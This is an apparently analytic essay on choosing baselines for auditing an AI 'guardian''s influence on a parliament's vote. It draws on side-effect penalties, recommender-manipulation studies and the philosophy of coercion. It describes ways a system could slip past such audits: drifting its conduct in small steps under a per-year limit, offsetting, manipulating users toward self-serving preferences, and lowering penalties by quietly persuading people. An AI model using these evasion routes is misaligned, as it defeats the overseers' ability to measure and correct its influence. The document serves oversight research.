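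Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025) found a similar result for AI in *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, a study of around 2,000 parents of teenagers in the US, Canada and the UK. Telling parents about possible harms from unstructured AI use increased their support for banning AI in schools, but did not change their own demand for it. The parents would also pay more for an AI subscription when more of their children's peers used AI, as ECONtribute's *AI for homework* reports. An auditor who looked only at what these parents bought would overestimate how much they like a world with AI. The auditor could make the same mistake with a country that refuses to give up a guardian's protection while its neighbours keep theirs.

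### Choosing a comparison feed

Social media companies can keep a control group of users whose feeds aren't ranked by an algorithm. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) compared nearly two million daily active accounts that Twitter had kept on a newest-first feed with accounts that saw posts selected and ordered by an algorithm. In six of the seven countries studied, the algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left.

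"Amplified" here means relative to the chronological feed, which has biases of its own. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) found that news outlets were much more dominant in the chronological feed, and notes that this feed is easier to spam. The algorithm's measured effect on news outlets might therefore be quite different if the baseline were a random selection of posts. The control group also read posts by users who had learned what the algorithm promotes, so the comparison removes the algorithm only from some people's feeds, not from the whole platform.

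Facebook's algorithmic feed was itself changing during the 2020 US election. From 24 September to 23 December, Guess and colleagues (2023) moved randomly chosen users to a chronological feed and compared them with users who kept the algorithmic one. The share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed, and the two groups' political attitudes did not differ detectably.

But Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Facebook's owner, Meta, made 63 emergency changes to the algorithm during the experiment. They estimate that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% around that time. If the changes caused this whole drop and had been in force throughout the experiment, the ordinary algorithm would have shown only about 22% less untrustworthy content than the chronological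 feed, since 0.591 / 0.76 ≈ 0.78. The true correction is probably smaller, because the changes covered only part of the experiment. Bagchi and colleagues also note that the two studies measured untrustworthy content differently. Still, the experiment's result partly reflects the emergency changes rather than Facebook's normal algorithm.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment that gives a further reason to doubt that the algorithm had no political effect. The researchers paid 4,965 users of X, formerly Twitter, to stay on a randomly assigned feed, either algorithmic or chronological, for about seven weeks. Some users therefore switched the algorithm on, others switched it off, and the rest kept the feed they had.

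| Share of users who | Change from switching the algorithm on | Change from switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Share Republican policy priorities | +4.7 points | +0.9 points |
| Consider the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 points |
| Lack a positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 points | −0.8 points |
| Follow conservative accounts | +3.7 points | +0.2 points |

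Switching the algorithm off produced no statistically significant changes. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts they kept seeing in the chronological feed. An auditor who only switched the algorithm off would have missed the political influence it had already had.

Switching an algorithm on comes closer than switching it off to a comparison with a world where nobody built it, but only for people it hasn't yet changed. The 24% of participants who started on the chronological feed were an imperfect version of that group, because they had chosen the feed themselves and some had probably used the algorithm before. After twenty years of a guardian that everybody knows about, an auditor would not have even an imperfect version of that group. She would have results from a switching-on experiment only if somebody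 had run one before the launch.

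## Comparing with the AI's default policy

After twenty years, people can observe how the guardian normally behaves but not a world without it. A default-policy baseline therefore keeps the guardian in place and changes only its conduct. The auditor asks how a decision would have gone if the guardian had followed a fixed reference policy, such as doing nothing. Most of the technical work on this idea comes from research on side effects, the unwanted changes an AI makes while carrying out a task.

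### Three baselines and their faults

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, begin with a robot that must cross a room quickly. A vase stands in the shortest path, and the robot's reward doesn't mention vases, so the robot walks into it. Nobody can list everything a robot should leave alone, so, like Armstrong and Levinstein, they subtract a general penalty for changing the world:

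total reward = r − β × d(actual state, baseline state)

Here r is the reward for the task, d measures how far the actual state is from the baseline, and β sets how much the difference matters. With a suitable β, the robot takes the slightly longer way round the vase. A robot that has to make an omelette still breaks the eggs, because it can't earn its reward otherwise.

The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent started. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the problem with this baseline using a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant, where an agent is rewarded for reaching the other side of the room. A dish on the belt is moving towards a hungry diner, who will eat it. Because eating the sushi would irreversibly change the world from its starting state, the agent takes the dish off the belt on its way past. A guardian with this baseline would likewise have a reason to block every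 reform after it entered service.

The second baseline is the state the world would be in by now if the agent had never done anything. The diner eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent leaves the dish alone. But suppose the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent's task is to take it off. In the baseline, the vase breaks. Once the agent has rescued the vase, the world differs from the baseline, and the agent receives a penalty at every step. Its best plan is to take the vase off, collect the reward, and then put the vase back on the belt and let it break. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting.

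A guardian's equivalent of the vase might be a city it had saved from plague. Even milder reversals could be disastrous after twenty years. Naiff and Goel (2023) point out in *Low-impact agency* that undoing a change from long ago can cause severe harm because people may have made decisions that depend on it.

The third baseline, stepwise inaction, keeps everything the agent has done so far and removes only its latest action. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it safe, so the agent has no reason to put it back. But this baseline misses delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact a moment later. By the time it breaks, the agent's earlier action is part of the baseline, so the vase breaks there too. Krakovna and colleagues solve this with inaction rollouts, which are two simulated futures, one starting after the action and the other after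 doing nothing. In both, the agent does nothing from then on. The vase breaks only in the first, so the agent is penalized for putting it on the belt.

The penalty also needs a good measure of distance. Krakovna and colleagues use "relative reachability", the average loss in how easily the agent can reach each possible state:

d = average over all states s of max( R(baseline, s) − R(actual, s), 0 )

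R(x, s) is high if the agent can easily get from x to s and zero if it can't get there at all. For example, two vases that can each be intact or broken have four possible states. If both are intact in the baseline, all four states are reachable. Breaking one vase makes two states unreachable, so d is 0.5 (ignoring how long each state takes to reach). Breaking both makes three unreachable, so d is 0.75. A cruder measure, based only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline, gives the maximum penalty in both cases, so an agent that had already broken one vase would have no reason to avoid breaking the other.

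These are early results from small toy grids in which the program could simulate inaction perfectly. On a scale where 1 is the best possible performance and 0 is the unwanted behaviour, relative reachability scored 0 in the sushi restaurant with the starting-state baseline, and its usual version scored 0 in the vase test with the inaction baseline. Stepwise inaction did well in both. Krakovna and colleagues say that computing their measure exactly is infeasible in anything more complex than such grids.

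In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) built a harder test, a grid game in which patterns grow and change by themselves. Agents trained only to score points tended to cause large side effects, and a simple penalty made them safe only in limited situations. The paper found a disadvantage in every baseline it considered and called choosing the best one for training "very much an unsolved problem".

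Researchers still use these ideas. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses stepwise inaction so that an agent is never penalized twice for one action or penalized for not acting. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) includes an extension of attainable utility preservation, a related method that penalizes an agent for changing how well it could pursue other goals.

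### When doing nothing is dangerous

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) argues that inaction is often a poor default. A cleaning robot can safely stop at any time, but an AI driving a car on a highway can't. Inaction from the start is no better if the AI took over a car that was already moving. Krakovna and colleagues had noticed a related problem with a car on a winding road, where doing nothing always ends in a crash that would spill any coffee in the car. An AI that compares its effects with those of doing nothing therefore gets no penalty for spilling the coffee.

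A baseline that contains a disaster thus causes two errors. Preventing the disaster counts as a huge impact, and causing harm that the disaster would have caused anyway counts as no impact. Suppose the guardian is halfway through containing an outbreak in a port. If it stopped, the outbreak would spread, so it incurs a large penalty for continuing. But the guardian could ruin the port's trade without penalty if the outbreak would have ruined it too.

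A guardian's default therefore has to be a policy such as "stop catastrophes and otherwise keep silent", which needs careful writing. Lindner and colleagues suggest that experts could design safe defaults for tasks that need continuous control, but warn that this takes time and isn't always feasible.

They also argue that offsetting is sometimes desirable. In an example they take from earlier work, an agent going shopping opens the front door, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. With stepwise inaction and rollouts, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door. Closing the door doesn't reduce that penalty, so the agent has no incentive to close it. A guardian that closed a country's borders during an outbreak would be in the same position afterwards. It has already been penalized for closing them, and leaving them closed adds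 no penalty because they stay closed if it does nothing. Reopening them would be a new change, and might carry a new penalty.

Lindner and colleagues conclude that researchers need a new baseline that lets an agent clean up after itself without undoing its task. Naiff and Goel suggest a compromise in which the agent compares whole policies over a limited period. The agent would then have a reason to reopen a border it closed last month, but not to reverse something it did twenty years ago.

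### Changes in what people want

Vases don't have opinions about the robot. Carroll and colleagues apply the same kind of comparison to people, in the 2024 paper that asks what influence is relative to. They write θ for a person's cognitive state, which includes anything that affects how she evaluates the AI's actions, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, a set of scores that a person in that state would give to what the AI does. As θ changes over time, it traces out a path ξ = (θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, …). If π is the AI's policy and π₀ is a policy of always doing nothing, the AI influences the person when:

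P(ξ | π) ≠ P(ξ | π₀)

An AI's policy influences a person if the probabilities of the different paths her mind might take differ from what they would be if the AI did nothing. An objective creates an incentive to influence her if every policy that is best for that objective influences her. Influence doesn't require intent, so even a policy of acting at random would count if the random actions happened to change her.

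In their main example, an AI can either do nothing or show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and doing nothing turns him back. These are the scores he gives:

| Bob's state | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| As he was originally | 10 | −100 |
| As a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the AI maximizes the total of the scores Bob gives at each step. Over two steps, doing nothing earns 20 and showing him the theories earns −100 + 100 = 0. Over three steps, doing nothing earns 30, but showing him the theories earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. An AI that plans three or more steps ahead will therefore convert Bob, although he strongly objects at the start. Converting him counts as influence because he would have stayed as he was if the AI had done nothing.

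Influence that meets this definition isn't necessarily bad. Carroll and colleagues use the same numbers for Diana as for Bob. Diana is lying tired on her couch, and her AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she hates when she is tired but wants once she has energy. Many people who object to what happens to Bob would be happy for Diana. Since the two cases are mathematically identical, any formula applied to those numbers gives the same result for both.

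Forbidding all influence is not much of a solution either. Carroll and colleagues tried a rule close to a non-interference clause: the AI maximizes the person's scores but must leave the probabilities of the paths exactly as they would be if it did nothing. In most of their examples, the only optimal policy under this rule was to do nothing.

They also have doubts about the inaction policy itself. They assume that one exists but admit that it is hard to define in practice, and they recommend extra caution about influence where it is especially hard to define. The difficulty appears in one of their own examples, where a website must show its users either news or clickbait. They treat news as inaction because a site that ranks posts by upvotes would probably show it by default, and they describe this choice as "somewhat arbitrary". If clickbait were the default instead, switching to news would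 count as influencing users.

Two years earlier, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) had tried a different default in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. Ideally, they would have compared a recommender's users with people who could see all the available content and freely choose among it. Since no such people exist, they used a recommender that picks items at random, and called the resulting changes in taste "natural preference shifts".

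The researchers tested this on simulated users. A recommender trained to maximize long-term engagement scored 7.49 for engagement, but its recommendations scored −1.09 when judged by users' "natural" tastes, the ones they would have developed with the random recommender. A second recommender, also trained to score well by users' natural and original tastes, scored 5.28 for engagement and 4.57 by the natural tastes. This suggests that the comparison can restrain a manipulative system with a moderate loss of engagement. However, the researchers designed the simulation so that manipulation would increase engagement, and real people's tastes are more complicated.

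Even a random recommender baseline includes a small presence effect, because the simulated users partly adapt their tastes to the content they expect to see later, and a random feed gives them expectations too. The "natural" tastes are therefore those of people used to a random feed, which may differ from the tastes of people with no feed at all.

### Why a silent guardian scores zero

Krakovna and colleagues assume that doing nothing "has the same effect as the agent being turned off" for that step. This is true in their sushi restaurant, because the diner doesn't know about the robot and wouldn't react if it were turned off. Lindner and colleagues mention in a footnote that the assumption doesn't always hold. Armstrong and Levinstein's original baseline was a world where the agent had never been deployed, which differs from inaction because "the mere presence of the agent can influence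 the environment".

When everybody knows about the guardian, the exception accounts for most of the effect. The chance of renewal is 30% when the guardian keeps silent and 95% when its operators switch it off.

If the default is "stop catastrophes and otherwise keep silent", the guardian followed it exactly and the shift is zero. To see what this leaves out, split the comparison with a world where nobody built the guardian into two parts:

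actual − never built = (actual − default) + (default − never built)

30 − 80 = (30 − 30) + (30 − 80)

A default-policy baseline measures only the first bracket. All 50 points of the guardian's effect are in the second, so the measured influence is zero, and it would still be zero if the effect were 70 points. Every presence effect of the default policy cancels out, because people know about the guardian in both situations being compared.

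Now suppose the default also includes the yearly report on disease risks. The table also includes a guardian that campaigns for the programme until its chance of renewal reaches 70%.

| What the guardian does | Chance of renewal | Shift if silence is the default | Shift if the yearly report is the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps silent | 30% | 0 | −15 |
| Publishes the yearly report | 45% | +15 | 0 |
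| Campaigns for the programme | 70% | +40 | +25 |

If the report is the default, silence counts as influence because it withholds something members would normally have had. The campaign shows up as influence under either default, which is a strength of this baseline. But changing the default doesn't recover the presence effect. With the report as the default, the baseline leaves out 45 − 80 = −35 points instead of −50.

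Carroll and colleagues' formal definition has the same gap. In their model, a person's next cognitive state depends on the present situation, her present state and what the AI does now, but not on what the AI would do in some other situation. The laboratory director in the earlier example gives up a virus study because she expects the guardian to stop it. Since she never starts, the guardian never acts, just as it never acts under the inaction policy. Her cognitive states therefore follow the same path in both cases, and the influence is zero by this definition. Her belief that the guardian would stop her is part of her initial state, θ₀, which the definition takes as given.

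An auditor could avoid this problem by changing the director's starting beliefs along with the guardian's policy. But the auditor would then have to work out what the director would have believed about a guardian with a different policy, so the test would no longer be as simple as comparing the guardian's policy with doing nothing.

The result is different if the baseline is literal inaction, with the guardian switched on but doing nothing for the whole twenty years. People might have relied on it at first, but they would have learned not to after the first pandemic it failed to stop, and the chance of renewal would have moved back towards 80%. This baseline captures most of the presence effect but, like the AI-free baseline, it would force the guardian to campaign.

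Using a default of leaving decisions to people doesn't help either. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a proposal by Kosoy for agents that can hand any decision over to a human. The reference value is how well things would go if the agent handed over every decision. The guardian already leaves the vote entirely to the parliament, so it again makes no difference compared with this default.

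### Choosing a default for its effects

If nothing that happens under the default counts as influence, whoever chooses the default can influence people without an audit detecting it. The guardian's makers could choose silence if they wanted the parliament to drop its programme, or the yearly report if they wanted to save it, and an audit would find no influence in either case. They could even choose a default of publishing frightening photographs of the year's worst outbreaks. If that raised the chance of renewal to 70%, the measured shift would still be zero.

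Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, deals with part of this problem. Chen proposes insuring AI agents action by action. A contract lists a safe default for each kind of action, such as saving a draft instead of sending an email, or drafting a payment for approval instead of paying an invoice. The agent then pays:

charge = risk if it acts − risk if it takes the safe default

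If the result is negative, the charge is zero. The operator can't change the default after seeing the charge, so they can't pick one that makes the agent's action look harmless.

Even if the default is fixed early, someone can still choose it for its effects. As a further safeguard, Chen requires the default to be the least committing action that serves the same intent. This works for emails because a draft that nobody reads has no effect on anyone. A guardian's closest equivalent to an unsent draft is silence, but its silence helps lower the chance of renewal to 30%.

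Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, model an AI's actions separately from the way the system presents information and frames people's options, which its designers and institutions decide. This is useful because an auditor can then attribute some changes in people to the AI and others to its makers. Kanwal and Tran would limit influence relative to a reference policy, and think the right one depends on the context. In the parliament's case, the makers would be responsible for all 50 points and the guardian for none. That seems about right if the makers chose silence, but it leaves open who was entitled to make that choice for the parliament.

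A default can also drift. Suppose the clause compares the guardian's conduct each year with its conduct the year before, and allows a shift of up to ten points. The guardian could become slightly more outspoken each year, adding nine points each time, and raise the chance of renewal from 30% to 75% in five years without breaching the clause. An auditor can prevent this by keeping a running total measured from the original default, which would reach 45 points after the five years. Chen proves that, under such a system, splitting one large action into many small ones leaves the total charge unchanged, provided that the insurer can observe the total and the agent can't reset it.

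Habit also changes what doing nothing means, because people may notice when a guardian doesn't do something they have learned to expect. If a guardian has published a report every year for nineteen years and skips the twentieth, some members would take this to mean that there was nothing to report, and the chance of renewal might fall from 45% to 20%. Publishing the report as usual would then count as a shift of 25 points if the baseline is stepwise inaction, but as no shift if the baseline is the guardian's default of publishing every year.

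### Who answers for people's reactions

Alex Turner, who proposed the non-obstruction test, also described a problem he called clinginess, in which an AI avoids having certain effects itself and also stops other people from having them. Suppose an AI moves a vase within reach of a person who could not reach it before, and that person decides to break it. Somebody has to decide whether the AI's side effects include the broken vase. Wainwright and Eckersley remark that a full account of an agent's effects would require theories of causality and moral responsibility.

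One option is to hold the AI responsible for everything that would have gone differently if it had done nothing. The broken vase then counts against it, so it has a reason to keep people away from vases. If the guardian published its report under this rule, it would be responsible for the full 15-point shift in the members' votes. It could reduce its penalty by making the report too dull to read or by quietly persuading members to ignore it.

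The other option is to treat people's reactions as their own, so that the AI is responsible for moving the vase but not for anything people do afterwards. This removes its reason to restrain people, but gives it a reason to get them to do its work. No report, lie or threat would count against the guardian, because the members cast the votes.

Turner could not find a neutral way to distinguish a person who breaks a vase at gunpoint from one who breaks it by choice, and came to doubt that any neat solution could avoid value judgments about acceptable influence. The first option might work for a robot that few people have heard of. Preventing people from reacting is itself a large change, so a penalty that covers it might lead the robot to leave people alone. But the guardian is already leaving the members alone, and they are reacting to the fact that it exists. If it were penalized for those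 reactions, it could lower its penalty only by influencing how the members think.

A default-policy baseline falls between the two options. The guardian isn't responsible for reactions to its default policy, but it is responsible for reactions to anything else it does. There is a good argument for this baseline, because an agent can answer only for departures from a known policy. A bank with published opening hours doesn't interfere with a customer who plans her day around them, even though different hours would have changed her plans, but it does interfere if it closes one afternoon without notice. In the same way, members who know that the guardian stops pandemics and never comments on votes have accurate information about their world, and what they do with it is up to them. The guardian can also always obey this rule by sticking to its policy.

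This is hard to improve on as a rule for the guardian's daily conduct, but it depends heavily on people knowing the default policy. Some members are relying on the guardian to deal with measles, which its policy doesn't cover. Because the guardian hasn't departed from that policy, its score is zero even if it is aware of their mistake and could correct it in a sentence. If silence is the default, the correction would even count as a departure. A default that people can fairly be expected to plan around would have to include telling them what it covers.

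The argument also excuses only an agent that had no say in the policy. If the guardian wrote its default policy or can revise it, it could have foreseen the 50 points as well as anyone, so having followed the policy is a much weaker defence.

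## Comparing with what the AI is expected or obliged to do

Whoever writes the guardian's default policy also decides which of its effects an audit will count, so an auditor needs a standard for judging the policy itself. With a norm-based baseline, that standard is what people expect of the guardian or what it owes them. The auditor then estimates how a decision would have gone if the guardian had followed that standard.

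### Why no default is neutral

Silence may seem to need no such justification, because it looks like the absence of any influence. Thaler and Sunstein (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism*, challenge this way of thinking with the example of an employer that offers a retirement savings plan. Their argument goes like this:

1. Some rule must apply to employees who never return the form. The employer either enrols them or leaves them out.
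2. The rule affects how many people save. In one study, initial enrolment rose from 49% to 86% when employees had to opt out instead of opting in.
3. Neither rule is the natural one. "No law of nature" says that people who do nothing should save nothing. Making everybody choose is just a further rule, with its own effect: more people enrol than when they have to opt in, but fewer than when enrolment is automatic.
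4. The employer can't always solve the problem by copying what most people would choose anyway, because their choice may depend on the rule.

Car insurance illustrates the last step. Sunstein and Thaler (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, compare two US states. New Jersey's standard policy was cheaper and gave drivers no right to sue, and only about 20% paid extra for the full right. Pennsylvania's standard policy included the full right to sue, and 75% kept it. Sunstein and Thaler see no reason to think that drivers in the two states wanted different things.

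They conclude that planners can't avoid influencing people and should choose the arrangement that makes those people better off. Sunstein (2024) would test whether people are better off mainly by their own judgments.

The guardian's makers were in the employer's position because they had to give it some policy on votes. The chance of renewal is 30% if the guardian stays silent and 45% if it reports every year. A third policy would be for the guardian to ask the parliament each year whether it wants a report, but the question alone might remind members of the risks.

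But the argument establishes less than Thaler and Sunstein conclude. In *The inevitability argument for choice architecture and the evidence-based view*, Ivanković and Moles (2025) point out that a cafeteria manager who knows that people choose the most visible food could arrange it for profit or at random, and so avoid steering customers for their own good. Any arrangement will still have some effect, but hardly anybody disputes that. A contributor to Cato Unbound, an online magazine, complains that calling paternalism inevitable encourages people to stop asking whether they want it. So the inevitability argument shows that silence doesn't count as the baseline just because it is silence, but it doesn't supply another baseline.

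### Unavoidable effects and intended ones

Critics also object that an unavoidable effect differs from an intended one. Hausman and Welch, quoted in *In Defense of Intentionally Shaping People's Choices*, see an important difference between choices that somebody has shaped on purpose and choices that nobody has, even if flawed reasoning affects both equally. On this view, a guardian that keeps silent because its makers never thought about votes differs from one that keeps silent to end the programme, even though both leave the chance of renewal at 30%.

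Ivanković and Moles reply that this difference becomes insignificant when someone can reliably predict the effects of every option, including leaving things alone. In their example, an expert named Carolyn arranges a school cafeteria to promote certain foods, and loses her job after customers protest. The remaining staff then put up nearly the same arrangement by accident. Her successor, James, knows as much as she did about what the arrangement will do, and happily leaves it in place. A customer who objected to Carolyn has the same grounds for objecting to James. "Naïve Bill", by contrast, understands the effects of only one arrangement. Customers can fairly complain if he tries it out, because he could have refrained.

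The predictions only have to be roughly right about customers as a group. A capable guardian would easily meet this standard, which puts it in James's position of knowing what its silence will do and staying silent. But proving what it knew could be difficult. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* shows that observers can't infer from an AI's behaviour alone how harmful it believes its decisions to be, so an auditor would need other evidence, such as the guardian's own forecasts.

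If this reply is right, the guardian is accountable for the effects of its silence. But Ivanković and Moles leave open which arrangement a planner should choose, so an auditor still needs a norm for judging the silence.

### Two meanings of "normal"

In his essay "Coercion" (1969), the philosopher Robert Nozick used the "normal or natural or expected course of events", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him, as the baseline for deciding whether a proposal would make somebody worse off. "Expected" can mean what people predict, which gives a statistical baseline, or what morality requires, which gives a moral one. The two usually agree. For example, morality requires strangers not to attack us, and we predict that they won't.

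What is expected can differ from what is morally required, as in Nozick's example of a slave owner who beats his slave every morning. One day the owner proposes to skip the next beating if the slave does something for him. The proposal can only improve the slave's situation compared with what usually happens, but if he refuses, he will be worse off than morality requires, because nobody should be beating him at all.

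Nozick used whichever baseline the affected person prefers, which for the slave is the moral one. A parliament has no single preferred baseline. Members who want the surveillance programme would prefer one in which the guardian speaks about disease risks, while members who oppose it would prefer one in which the guardian stays silent. Alan Wertheimer's book *Coercion* (1987) avoids this difficulty by setting the baseline at how well off the person ought to be, which often depends on what rights she has.

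The statistical baseline is especially weak for a guardian because there is only one guardian. An auditor can compare a doctor's conduct with that of other doctors, but the guardian's own habits set the baseline for its conduct, as the slave owner's do.

Normality also affects which events people regard as causes. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2013) describes an assassin who has poison but decides not to use it. A bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's coffee, and the victim survives. Most people would deny that the antidote saved him. Yet under the definition of causation that the paper starts from, the antidote is a cause of his survival, because it would have made the difference if the assassin had used the poison.

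The definition needs imagined cases to handle overdetermination, such as a forest fire that lightning and an arsonist's match were each enough to start. Without the match, the lightning would have made the difference. Halpern and Hitchcock therefore rank possible worlds by how normal they are, and add a condition:

a comparison world counts only if it is at least as normal as the actual world

The antidote is no longer a cause, because a world where somebody poisons the coffee fails this test, but the lightning still is, because a world without lightning or arson passes. The condition also fits experiments they cite, in which people were more likely to say an action caused an outcome if it violated a policy.

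Suppose the parliament narrowly drops its programme, and would have kept it if the guardian had stated that it doesn't deal with measles. By this definition, the guardian's silence caused the result only if a world with the statement is at least as normal as the actual one. This condition holds if the guardian owes people the statement and usually makes it. But if the guardian owes the statement and has never made it, an auditor may be unable to say which world is more normal. The condition then fails, so the silence doesn't count as a cause.

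*Combining Probabilistic, Causal, and Normative Reasoning in CP-logic* (2015) criticizes Halpern and Hitchcock for using a single normality ranking for both what is usual and what is right. It proposes using probabilities for the first and separate norms for the second. An auditor also has good reason to keep the two separate, because otherwise a guardian could hide a breach of duty by repeating it until it became usual.

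### When an omission counts

Richens, Beard and Thompson, in *Counterfactual harm* (2022), make the choice of baseline an explicit part of their definition. In simplified form:

harm = average of max( benefit under the default action − actual benefit, 0 )

The default can be any action or policy that suits the question. Suppose a set of golf clubs is worth 1 to a man, and a woman he knows doesn't give him one. If she had no obligation to, the default is that he gets no clubs, and the harm is 0 − 0 = 0. If she is a clerk in a golf shop and he has already paid, the default is that she hands the clubs over, and the harm is 1 − 0 = 1, even though in both cases she only fails to give him something.

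The guardian is like the acquaintance if it owes people nothing beyond stopping catastrophes, and like the clerk if it also owes them a clear statement of what it doesn't cover. Suppose such a statement would raise the chance of renewal from 30% to 45%, as the yearly report would, but answering only members who asked would raise it to 33%, because few would think to ask.

| What the guardian owes people about its coverage | Chance of renewal in the baseline | Shift if it keeps silent | Shift if it publishes the statement |
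|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 0 | +15 |
| An answer to any member who asks | 33% | −3 | +12 |
| A public statement of what it does not cover | 45% | −15 | 0 |

Under a ten-point limit, the guardian must keep the statement to itself in the first two rows and publish it in the last. This baseline's main strength is that it can count omissions as interference. If the guardian owes it to the members to correct their mistake about measles, staying silent is interference, whereas correcting them counted as interference when silence was the default.

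The last row has the same figures as a default policy of publishing the yearly report. But the guardian's makers can change a default policy, while they can't cancel a duty to publish by announcing that the guardian will keep silent. Similarly, a golf shop still owes a customer the clubs they paid for, even if it announces that it never hands over goods after payment.

Like the default-policy baseline, this one leaves out the effects of a guardian that does everything it should. Richens and colleagues describe a similar case where a doctor follows the clinical guidelines and the patient dies of an allergic reaction to the treatment. The doctor caused no harm compared with following the guidelines, but did cause harm compared with giving no treatment. A norm-based baseline can likewise show that the guardian did nothing wrong, but not how much difference it made.

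### Deciding what the guardian owes

An auditor needs a theory of the guardian's duties before she can measure anything against this baseline. In the encyclopedia entry *Coercion*, Kiener reports that critics consider definitions of coercion circular or redundant if they depend on moral judgments. Both objections could apply to this baseline.

Suppose the non-interference clause forbids influence, and influence means a departure from the guardian's duties. If the guardian's only duty about votes is to obey the clause, the definition is circular, because the auditor must already know what counts as influence to tell whether the guardian has departed from that duty. Writing the duties separately from the clause, such as a duty to state what the guardian covers, removes the circularity.

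The percentages are redundant for finding a breach, since an auditor who knows the guardian withheld a statement it owed has already found one. But they still show how serious the breach was. Withholding a statement that would have moved the vote by 15 points matters more than withholding one that no member would have read.

Halpern and Hitchcock respond to a related worry, that their account makes causation depend on values. They reply that what would happen under each possible change is still objective. Values enter only when people decide which events caused an outcome, and a major purpose of such judgments is to assign responsibility. People can also give reasons for or against a choice of norms, as a lawyer must when arguing about who caused an injury.

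This reply partly works for the vote, since auditors can agree on the percentages while they argue about the duty. But the lawyer can draw on a long record of cases about shops and doctors, while auditors will have only loose analogies until people build guardians and argue over their conduct.

### How expectations drift

Expectations also change as people get used to the guardian. *Coercion: Nozick* (2026), a teaching handout, discusses Nozick's example of a drowning man whose rescuer wants something in return. If the man refuses and the rescuer leaves, he is worse off than normal in a place where people routinely save the drowning, but not in one where they normally let them drown. Twenty years of dependable rescue by a guardian would make rescue normal for a country, so the country would then be worse off than normal if it refused the guardian's terms and got no help.

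Suppose the guardian begins to stop 40% of local measles outbreaks, which lie outside its task. At first, people expect it to stop none. Each year, their expectation moves halfway towards what it did. In the fifth year, it returns to its original task.

| Year | Share of outbreaks people expect it to stop | Share it stops | Departure from expectation, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 40% | +40 |
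| 2 | 20% | 40% | +20 |
| 3 | 30% | 40% | +10 |
| 4 | 35% | 40% | +5 |
| 5 | 37.5% | 0% | −37.5 |

By the fourth year, an auditor who uses people's expectations as the baseline finds little to report, although the guardian is doing exactly what it did in the first. Its real effect may be growing, because people have come to count on it. When the guardian goes back to its original task, the auditor records a departure almost as large as the first one.

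Smoking rules have drifted in this way. The contributor to Cato Unbound recalls that banning smoking on aeroplanes once seemed a reasonable middle position. Later, banning it in bars and restaurants became the middle position, and banning it only on aeroplanes seemed relatively hands-off. Someone who compared each new ban only with the rules people were used to would have seen a series of modest steps.

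A moral baseline should be steadier, since a habit doesn't create a duty by itself. But people easily confuse habits with duties. Halpern and Hitchcock note that less than a hundred years ago, schools often forced left-handed pupils to write with their right hands, as if most people's habit made the alternative wrong. After the guardian has been silent about votes for twenty years, people might similarly conclude that it should never speak about them, even to correct a dangerous mistake.

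Sometimes, though, a habit does change what somebody owes. If a country closed its laboratories because the guardian had been stopping its measles outbreaks for years, the guardian would wrong the country by quitting without notice, even if it had never owed the service. Other habits create no such duty. *Coercion: Frankfurt* (2026), a companion handout, gives Harry Frankfurt's example of a merchant who raises his prices, which leaves his customers worse off than before, though he has only made them a poorer offer.

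The country has a stronger complaint than the customers, who may be able to shop elsewhere, because it can't rebuild its laboratories quickly. An auditor could keep the baseline from drifting by using only the expectations people had when the guardian entered service, but then the country would have no complaint.

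## Comparing with what people would decide on reflection

A reflective baseline is a standard for people's decisions, unlike the guardian's duties and default policy, which are standards for its conduct. The auditor compares what people actually decide with what they would decide after informed and undistorted reflection. The parliament has a 30% chance of voting for renewal as things are, and would have a 60% chance after reflection.

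To arrive at a figure like 60%, an auditor has to specify who reflects, what information they have, how long they get and what they are protected from. Here, the members who will vote do the reflecting, with the values they have now. They know what the guardian covers, how reliable it is, what the programme costs and what it has caught so far. They don't know whether an outbreak is coming next year, because knowing would push the chance close to 0% or 100%. They have a month and can talk to one another, but nobody lies to them, threatens them or argues on the guardian's behalf. The figure might be quite different if they had only a week, or if experts took their place.

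### Whose reflection, and how much of it

Philosophers worked on these choices long before anyone planned a guardian, mostly to explain what makes something good. In 1952 Roderick Firth appealed to the reactions of an ideal observer. According to a summary from the Swiss university EPFL, this observer knows every nonmoral fact, can picture all of them, has no personal stake, is dispassionate and consistent, and is normal in all other respects. Firth left out moral facts to avoid a circle, since an observer who already knew what was good could hardly be used to define it. Because this observer is nobody in particular, its reactions might show what a good decision would be, but not what this parliament would decide.

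Richard Brandt started from the actual person instead. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he called a desire rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts, uninfluenced by rewards, loaded language or anyone's prestige.

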